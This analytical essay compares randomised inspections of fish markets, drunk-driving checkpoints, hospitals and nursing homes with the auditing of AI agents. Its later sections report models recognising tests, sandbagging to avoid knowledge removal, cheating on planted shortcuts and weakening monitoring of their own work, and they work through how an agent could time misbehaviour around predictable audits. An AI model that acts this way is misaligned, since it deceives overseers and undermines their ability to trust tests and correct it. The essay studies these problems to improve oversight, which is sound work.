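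The Chilean model leads to the same conclusion in the long run. A vendor who can avoid half the fines at a cost of 2 keeps selling until the chance of a visit exceeds 16%. If the chances of a visit at two markets can total only 20%, an even split gives each market 10% and stops sales in neither, while putting the full 20% on one market stops sales there. If the total is 40%, an even split stops sales in both. Similarly, an overseer with very few reviewers might do better to announce that they will read every change an agent makes to one critical part of a program than to check a small sample of all its work.

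### Roadblocks in Rajasthan

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested fixed and rotating checkpoints for drunk drivers in 2010 and 2011. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly divided 223 police stations into three groups. At 75 stations, officers were to set up every checkpoint on the road that the local chief thought best for catching drunk drivers, on the same day each week as far as possible. At 72 stations, checkpoints rotated at random among the three best roads, on random days. The other 76 stations ran no campaign. Officers ran the checkpoints one to three times a week, always between 7 and 10 p.m., for one to three months.

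During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% across all stations with checkpoints. (The paper's abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section gives them for both kinds together.) Where checkpoints rotated, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the figure for deaths is less certain. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, puts these reductions at 29% and 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on accidents or deaths. The difference between the two kinds is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths.

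Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At those stations, each additional checkpoint per week meant about 0.5 fewer drunk drivers caught per night, and the number caught fell as the weeks passed. Neither happened where checkpoints rotated. But rotation also put police on three roads instead of one, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of unpredictability from that of wider coverage.

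The result for frequency differs from Chile's. According to J-PAL, rotating checkpoints reduced accidents and deaths more when they were more frequent, although Banerjee and colleagues consider their estimates too noisy to conclude much about the relationship. One possible explanation is that a vendor who watches a search learns which cooler the inspectors ignore, while a driver who passes a checkpoint doesn't learn how to beat a breathalyser. Drivers could still avoid the checkpoints by driving at other times, since the hours never changed. J-PAL reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% around rotating checkpoints, probably because some people drank earlier, but Banerjee and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in their later analysis.

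Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of drivers' learning to the data and used it to search for the best way to spend 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days:

| What drivers expect | Do police announce the start? | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crackdown of about three days | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| A crackdown of about three days | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
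| The true length and frequency | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The true length and frequency | Yes | More than 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

Announcing the start of the campaign helps in both cases, though the police still keep the dates of individual checkpoints secret. A short campaign concentrated on the main road best deters drivers who know the true odds, which partly supports Lazear. Even then, the police need a few checkpoints elsewhere, because drivers would switch to the other roads if they knew there were no police there.

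These results come from simulations that depend on how much drivers dislike meeting the police, which the data measure poorly. The estimate is so high that even a tiny chance of a checkpoint keeps the model's drivers at home, and a fall of 100% is hard to believe. In an earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019), the best unannounced campaign lasted 82 days if drivers expected a short crackdown. If they knew the odds, it lasted 21 days, with 75% of checkpoints on the main road. In both versions, the best campaign is shorter and more concentrated when drivers know the odds, but the exact figures are much less reliable.

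## Unannounced inspections of hospitals and nursing homes

A driver passes a police checkpoint in minutes, but a hospital inspection lasts days, and the staff soon know the inspectors are there. If the staff don't know the date, they can't prepare for that week in advance, but they can still change how they work once the inspectors arrive.

### From a fixed appointment to a window

To receive payments from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal safety standards. It can prove this by passing a private accreditor's inspections, known as surveys. One accreditor, the nonprofit Joint Commission, accredits about 22,000 healthcare organisations and programmes.

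Until the end of 2005, the Joint Commission inspected hospitals every three years, on dates they knew in advance. *JCAHO Update for Infection Control*, an article written before the change, quotes a consultant, Bob Bartels, as saying that in his firm's experience, programmes for keeping buildings and equipment safe were rarely fit for inspection until a month or so before the date.

The Joint Commission also made one-day visits to a random 5% of organisations each year. According to Relias Media's *Ding-dong! JCAHO calling*, these visits at first came at the midpoint of the three-year cycle, with 24 hours' notice and a list of the standards that inspectors would review. From January 2000 the Joint Commission gave no notice and came at any time from 9 to 30 months after the full inspection.

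In March 2003 its board decided to make all regular inspections unannounced from January 2006, as HME News (2003) reported. It planned to drop the one-day random visits at the same time. Hospitals therefore lost their fixed appointment but gained a longer quiet period. Under the old rules a surprise visit could come nine months after a full inspection, whereas the new rules ruled out a routine visit for the first 18 months. (Inspectors could still come to investigate a complaint.)

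The official window for an inspection now runs from 18 to 36 months after the last full one, but accrediting organisations usually come at 32 to 36 months, according to *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a set of new regulations from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Some facilities told the agency that they knew when to expect inspectors, because their accreditor came in the same week or month of every cycle, or collected a payment or confirmed an address shortly before the visit. Hospitals could also name "blackout" dates on which they preferred not to have a visit. Relias Media's *Are you prepared for an unannounced visit from the Joint Commission?* describes rules that allowed up to ten.

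### An hour's warning

Some accreditors also warned hospitals on the day of an inspection. Wright and Cooper (2023) reported in *Guidance on Unannounced Surveys, Blackout Dates, and Complaint Investigations*, a CMS letter to nine accrediting organisations, that this warning usually came 15 to 60 minutes ahead. They told accreditors to stop giving it and to stop accepting blackout dates. Morrissey (2025) reported in *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360* that the Joint Commission had dropped blackout dates and tightened its rules on notice by November 2025.

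The 2026 regulations, which take effect in June 2027, add the ban on advance notice to the definition of an unannounced survey. They also require accreditors to schedule visits so that facilities cannot predict them. An accreditor may still ask a hospital for its opening hours or surgery schedule, but CMS expects the accreditor to randomly vary how far ahead of the visit it asks, so that the request doesn't reveal the date.

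Hospitals objected to unannounced inspections, saying that people had used fake credentials to pose as inspectors and that advance notice helped security staff recognise the real ones. One commenter asked for 24 hours' notice and argued that this was too little time to prepare in ways that would change the outcome. CMS replied that inspectors can show identification at the door, and that even an hour may be long enough to adjust staff schedules or tidy the building.

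How much an hour helps staff prepare depends on what the inspectors examine. Staff can quickly clear a blocked corridor or call in extra nurses, but they cannot honestly create three years of missing fire-drill records or annual safety reviews in that time. Bartels expected gaps in such records to become a common problem under unannounced inspections. Surprise visits work best on these records because the records, like the files an AI agent has already handed over, concern finished work.

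### Deaths in inspection weeks

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined what happens to patients during inspections. It used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012, and compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Because hospitals did not choose the week, the two groups of patients should have been alike, and they were similar in their characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures.

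Patients who entered hospital during an inspection week were slightly less likely to die within 30 days:

| Hospitals | Deaths, surrounding weeks | Deaths, inspection weeks | Adjusted difference (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 | −0.74 to −0.03 |

The adjusted figures account for remaining differences between the patients. For all hospitals, the difference in mortality amounts to about 290 fewer deaths over the five years, though the range is about 25 to 540.

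Since both ranges almost reach zero, the researchers also tested how often chance would produce such a result. They shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. The real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals looked better simply because they took fewer patients.

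It is unclear what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile* (a bacterium that spreads in hospitals), in deaths after cardiac arrest or in two standard measures of patient safety. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the researchers suggest staff were more vigilant in general. Jena had thought it quite possible that the disruption of a visit would make care worse. The researchers suggest that the effect was larger in teaching hospitals because these have more staff to mobilise and have traditionally prepared intensively for accreditation.

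In a commentary on the study, AcademyHealth considers the surprise timing a good reason to think that inspections caused the fall in deaths, but notes that the evidence is observational and covers only Medicare patients. Care in inspection weeks might also have been a little better anyway if hospitals used their ten blackout dates to avoid inspections when senior doctors were away. But ten dates are few in a window of 18 months or more, and inspectors could still come on those dates.

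The result is also relevant to the request for 24 hours' notice. These hospitals had almost no warning, yet their care seems to have changed enough to affect how many patients died. Barnett, a doctor, concluded that inspectors do not see normal operations. "You're measuring the capacity of the hospital to mobilize the troops," he said in Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*.

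His study does not show that inspectors reached wrong verdicts, because most of the measures they focus on did not detectably change. More than 98% of facilities passed, so few could have been failed wrongly, though inspectors may have passed some that should have failed. An overseer has the same difficulty learning how an AI model normally behaves if the model can recognise tests.

The drop in deaths faded soon after the inspectors left. The researchers estimated that about 3,600 fewer patients would die if major teaching hospitals stayed as vigilant all year as they are during inspections. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to work out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*.

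### Nursing homes and the 15-month limit

State officials inspect US nursing homes on behalf of CMS, and the rules require a routine inspection at least every 15 months. In 2003, GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* reported that about a third of the most recent inspections had been predictable, which gave homes a chance to hide problems. One measure of predictability in a 2005 GAO follow-up was whether inspectors came within 15 days of the anniversary of their last visit. Even if a state spread its inspections evenly from the ninth month to the fifteenth, about 17% would fall in that 31-day period by chance.

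A nursing home can also time its effort without guessing the exact date of an inspection. After an inspection, the chance of another stays close to zero for about 35 weeks and then rises steeply. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) used detailed records of staffing, care and health and found that homes "slack" in the low-risk months and increase their effort as the next inspection approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern, so the extra effort probably isn't limited to appearances and paperwork.

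Barnett and colleagues found that hospitals changed their behaviour when inspectors arrived. Nursing homes respond earlier, adjusting over months to an inspection whose date they do not know. They can work out much of the likely timing from the date of their last inspection, whereas the Chilean fish vendors had to learn from experience when visits were likely.

Any deadline has this effect, even if the inspector chooses the date perfectly at random. Suppose an accreditor picks a date with equal probability from anywhere in the official window for hospitals, 18 to 36 months after the last visit. If nobody has come yet and the window is open, then

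$$\text{chance of a visit in the next month} = \frac{1}{\text{months left before the deadline}}.$$

The table compares this with a draw from the narrower window that accreditors tend to use, and with a schedule that has no deadline and makes a visit equally likely every month:

| Months since the last visit | Random date in months 18–36 | Random date in months 32–36 | Same chance every month |
|---|---|---|---|
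| 6 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 18 | 5.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 16.7% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 32 | 25% | 25% | 3.7% |
| 35 | 100% | 100% | 3.7% |

With the narrow window, a hospital knows that no routine inspection will come in 32 months out of 36. With the schedule in the last column, one can come in any month. That schedule needs the same number of visits as the wide window, one every 27 months on average, but leaves about 26% of hospitals without an inspection for more than three years. To cut that share to 1%, the accreditor would have to raise the monthly chance of inspection to 12%, which would more than triple the number of visits.

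Regulators set inspection deadlines so that no facility goes unchecked for too long. CMS kept its 36-month limit for accredited facilities, though it agreed that the cycle makes inspections somewhat predictable. A regulator could keep the deadline and add a few random visits in the months when an inspection is otherwise unlikely. CMS already does something similar in nursing homes, although it designed those visits to check the work of state inspectors. Federal teams re-inspected 424 homes between March 2002 and December 2004, on average 26 days after the state's visit, according to GAO's *Nursing Homes*. The country had roughly 17,500 homes at the time, so a home's chance of a second visit was below 1% a year.

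Spreading a fixed number of inspections more evenly may or may not improve care. A home that now slacks for eight months would have a reason to keep up its standards. But if the chance of a visit in any one month were too small to matter, homes might slack all year, like the drivers in Lazear's example who speed everywhere when police are few and hidden.

Inspectors have also missed the deadline for many homes. Only 57.6% of nursing homes had a routine inspection in fiscal 2023, according to an analysis reported by McKnight's Long-Term Care News. At the end of that year, 11.3% had gone more than 24 months without one, and another 757 homes, or 5.1%, had gone more than 36 months. These delays make the inspection date harder to guess, but they also leave homes uninspected for longer.

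### Staffing on the days without an inspector

Extra random visits would shorten the gaps between inspections, but inspectors would still see only how staff behave with an inspector present. To learn how staff behave on other days, regulators need records that homes produce whether or not anybody visits.

Older staffing figures for nursing homes covered only a short period around the annual inspection. *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2019) reports that daily payroll records for a whole year showed lower staffing than those figures. Grabowski, one of the researchers, said the likely reasons were that homes had reported their own numbers and that staffing was abnormally high around inspections. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from exaggerated reports and how much from extra staff working around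 inspections.

To report good payroll figures, a nursing home has to employ enough people all year or falsify its accounts, so noticing that an inspector has arrived doesn't help it. But hours worked are a poor measure of how well staff treat residents, so inspections are still needed. Inspectors may also misjudge what they find. GAO's 2003 review examined 76 state inspections that had officially found no actual harm to residents, all at homes with a history of poor care. In 39% of them, the inspectors had recorded problems serious enough to count as actual harm, such as avoidable pressure sores, but had rated them as less severe.

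## AI models that anticipate or recognise a test

An AI model has to infer from what it reads that it is being tested, whereas hospital staff know an inspection has begun when the inspectors arrive. Recent models often do so. A model may also have seen the test questions in its training data.

### Questions newer than the model

Training is a form of pre-computation for an AI model, and it helps most when a test question was already in the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes how large collections of training text were searched for test questions. In a collection that ends in 2022, the share of questions classed as contaminated was 27.7% for MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam for models, and 32.6% for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Newer tests were absent from older collections but gradually appeared in later ones.

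To avoid this, LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, keeps adding new contest problems and records when each one came out. An evaluator can then score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Models did clearly worse on those problems than on older ones, and researchers have usually taken such a gap as a sign that the models had memorised some of the older answers.

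*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) measured a similar gap in competition mathematics. On a seven-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on problems from before its cutoff. The gaps for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were 0.44 and 0.40 points, and the paper calls only Gemini's significant. Only 29 of the problems were new to all three models, and harder competitions in 2025 could explain some of the gap.

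Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, examined whether such gaps really measure memory. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a period of 26 months and made two kinds of question from them. For one kind, they removed words from a paper's summary and asked models to fill in the blanks. For the other, an AI model turned the paper's theorems into problems that take more than five steps to solve. Three of the models they tested on both kinds scored as follows:

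| Model | Blanks, before cutoff | Blanks, after cutoff | Physics problems, before cutoff | Physics problems, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.7% | 49.0% | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.2% | 32.7% | 14.3% | 16.8% |

The models filled in fewer blanks correctly for papers newer than their training text, but solved slightly more of the problems based on new papers. Other models tested on an earlier collection of papers had a larger drop on blanks, of 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite LiveCodeBench's problems without changing their solutions, and the gap in scores between old and new problems disappeared.

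Prepared answers therefore seem to help mainly when a question closely follows wording that the model saw in training. An overseer can make them useless by writing a new question, or perhaps by rewriting an old one. The benefit was also modest, since even the largest of these drops was only about a ninth of the model's score. With Oechslin's tables, by contrast, nearly all the work of breaking a password was already done. New questions make memorised answers unhelpful but still test the model's general skill, which is usually what the evaluator wants to measure. A model may have trained on the material even if its scores show no gap.

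Even a recent question may be unsafe if its answer is stored somewhere the model can reach. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted its answers. A question about an event that has not happened yet avoids this problem because it has no answer to decrypt.

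### Forecasting events and inspections

ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of questions about future events. Forecasters give each event a probability $p_i$. Once the outcome $o_i$ is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the benchmark calculates their Brier score over $n$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

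Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists early results. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The best models of the time scored about 0.122 if they could see a crowd's forecasts on some questions, and 0.136 if they could not. A forecaster who always gave 69% to whatever then happened would score about 0.096, so even the superforecasters were far from perfect foresight.

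AI systems have since caught up. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark the paper calls relatively easy. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled people. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

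A more direct comparison had a similar result. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots did worse, losing by 12.08 points per question, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

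These contests were not designed to measure how well a model can predict an audit, but an inspectorate that picks its dates by habit or in reaction to the news creates a forecasting question like any other. De Neufville describes an AI agent that followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, and estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An agent with access to old inspection reports and staff holiday dates could study an inspector's habits in the same way.

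An agent would not need to predict the exact date of an inspection to cheat profitably. Suppose an inspector averages one visit every ten weeks, but habit makes the chance of a visit 19% in five of those weeks and 1% in the other five. If the chance were 10% every week, a penalty of twenty times the gain would deter cheating, because the expected penalty would be twice the gain. In a 1% week the expected penalty is only a fifth of the gain, so an agent that can tell the weeks apart waits for one of those. If the inspector instead rolled a ten-sided die each Monday and visited only on a 1, even a superforecaster could do no better than estimate a 10% chance for every week.

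### Numbers picked at random by people and models

An overseer without dice may pick a number themselves, but people are bad at choosing randomly. West and Potts (2025) write in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that people choose 7 too often, a bias psychologists described in the 1970s, and may think repeated numbers look less random, even though random sequences contain repeats.

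An AI overseer may be worse at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When the range was 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of cases, and 85% of its coin flips came up heads. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. Models from five other families also each had a favourite number between 1 and 100, though mostly not the same one.

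Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes the problem worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of untuned and tuned models, and in every pair the tuned model's choices were less even. West and Potts found that tuned models also avoid repeating numbers in a sequence, whereas an untuned model repeated them about as often as expected by chance.

A fair choice among 100 numbers has 6.6 bits of min-entropy, the measure that Jain and colleagues use for quantum beacons, while the choice that gave 42 in 78% of cases has 0.36 bits. If a model with this bias picked one of an agent's 100 changes to review, the 99 less likely changes would have an average chance of 0.22% of being reviewed, compared with 1% in a fair draw. An overseer that avoids repeats creates another weakness, because whatever it has just checked becomes the least likely to be checked next. Nursing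 homes are similarly unlikely to be inspected again in the months after an inspection.

An overseer, human or AI, can avoid this flaw by taking the number from dice, a beacon or a secure generator.

### How often models notice a test

An unpredictable date hides a test only until the model reads the scenario, which may seem too neat or too dramatic to be real. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models had shown almost no evaluation awareness a few months earlier, but by then they were approaching the level of American models.

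The simplest way to measure this awareness is to search the reasoning a model writes before it answers for remarks about being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked such remarks while the company trained o3 to solve harder problems. The remarks became ten times as common on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, even though this stage of training included no such tests. Forkast reported in 2026 that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had counted similar remarks in two later OpenAI models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to score 3,000 honesty-test answers from each of six freely downloadable models.

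A model may also notice a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal activity with specialised tools. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. The rates come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

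| Model | Share of samples | What the evaluator counted |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in training | 2% | Written remarks about an alignment test |
| o3, later in training | 20.6% | The same |
| GPT-5.5, a pre-release version | 43% | Written remarks in Apollo's tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | The same |
| Six downloadable models | 0.2% or less | Explicit remarks or a change of strategy |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice |
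| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | The same |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | The same |

The two figures of 43% measure different things, so they do not show that the two models are equally aware of being tested. Rates also depend on the test, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench* to separate the model's influence from the test's. They collected transcripts of tests and of real use, then measured how reliably each model can tell them apart and how easily models recognise each test.

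A drop in how often a model writes about oversight is hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model records measurements that exceed a limit and has a reason to falsify them. In this scenario, o3 reasoned about graders and oversight in 54.9% of samples at the end of its problem-solving training and in 2.7% at release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. A forum overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, says that a version of Claude Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

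Random timing cannot compensate for a test that a model recognises. Say that one task in 100 is a test, placed at random, and that a model recognises nine tests in ten and mistakes one real task in twenty for a test. If it misbehaves on a fifth of the tasks it believes are real, the tests will show misbehaviour 2% of the time, while the true rate in real work is 19%. The chance that any given act of misbehaviour happens during a test is

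$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in 1,000, instead of the one in 100 that the overseer intended. A better random draw would change none of these figures. NoCherry has the same limit, because committing to a test set does not make its questions look like ordinary work.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence conflicts. The agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied did not react significantly when told only that they were being evaluated. But when they were told what the test was for, their performance shifted substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. All six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. A test can therefore make a model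 look worse than it is, as well as better.

Other results fit the more familiar worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, said in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task with a planted shortcut fell from 34% to 7% when one added line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57% to 53%.

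That experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It suggests that the disagreement with Hsu and Arnesen may arise because models released only weeks apart respond differently to the same sentence. On peralice's wider set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, so its lower cheating rate may partly reflect an ability to recognise traps.

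XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in a set of tests. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested.

cheema argues that a developer should measure the effect of awareness and publish it, because a rate like 43% shows neither which way the model's behaviour shifted nor how far. The public document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model reliably did so, its ability to recognise tests would hardly matter.

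### METR's verdict on one company's tests

Independent evaluators have begun to say that some tests give them little information. Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work, according to a passage of the system card that Ivanov quotes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, named evaluation awareness as its main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the same model.

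In August 2026 Anthropic made a broader case that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument relied partly on alignment tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

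That is weaker reassurance than a passed test usually gives, and it will not last if models keep improving. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says that the company made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

Cotra (2026), who investigates AI risk at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

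Developers therefore also look at agents' real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. If an overseer samples an agent's finished jobs, every job is real, so the agent has no artificial test to recognise. The agent may still behave differently where it thinks nobody keeps records, and the records must be kept where it can't tamper with them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

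### Can a penalty deter a model?

A developer can threaten a model with retraining, tighter restrictions or withdrawal from use. It is less clear whether models take such threats into account when they act.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that models sometimes consider oversight when deciding whether to follow an instruction. In one test, o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether there was any penalty for using code and whether anyone would see it, concluded that someone would, and leaned towards obeying. As its training went on, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in these tests, but its overall rate of misbehaviour showed no significant net change.

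A threatened penalty can also lead a model to hide what it can do, much as the Chilean vendors hid their hake in coolers. In another test, o3 learned that if it scored too well on a set of questions, its developers would remove some of its knowledge and not release the model. By the end of its problem-solving training, it was deliberately underperforming in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model did this at least partly to avoid those consequences.

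A low score in training makes the model less likely to repeat whatever earned it. Unlike a fine, it works even if the model has not been warned and fears nothing. But it can correct only the behaviour that graders catch. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model's written reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) adds that a strategic system might favour misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake, which would make a penalty hard to justify even after the overseer had found the fault.

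No published experiment seems to have tested whether randomly timed audits deter AI agents. The experiments described here changed what a model believed about a test or its consequences, but none compared a predictable schedule of checks with a random one. A trial like the one in Chile could make this comparison cheaply. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same jobs and tell both that a tenth of their work will be reviewed, choosing every tenth job for one group and a random tenth for the other. They would also need to check all the work without telling the agents, as the mystery shoppers did, to find out what the announced reviews missed.
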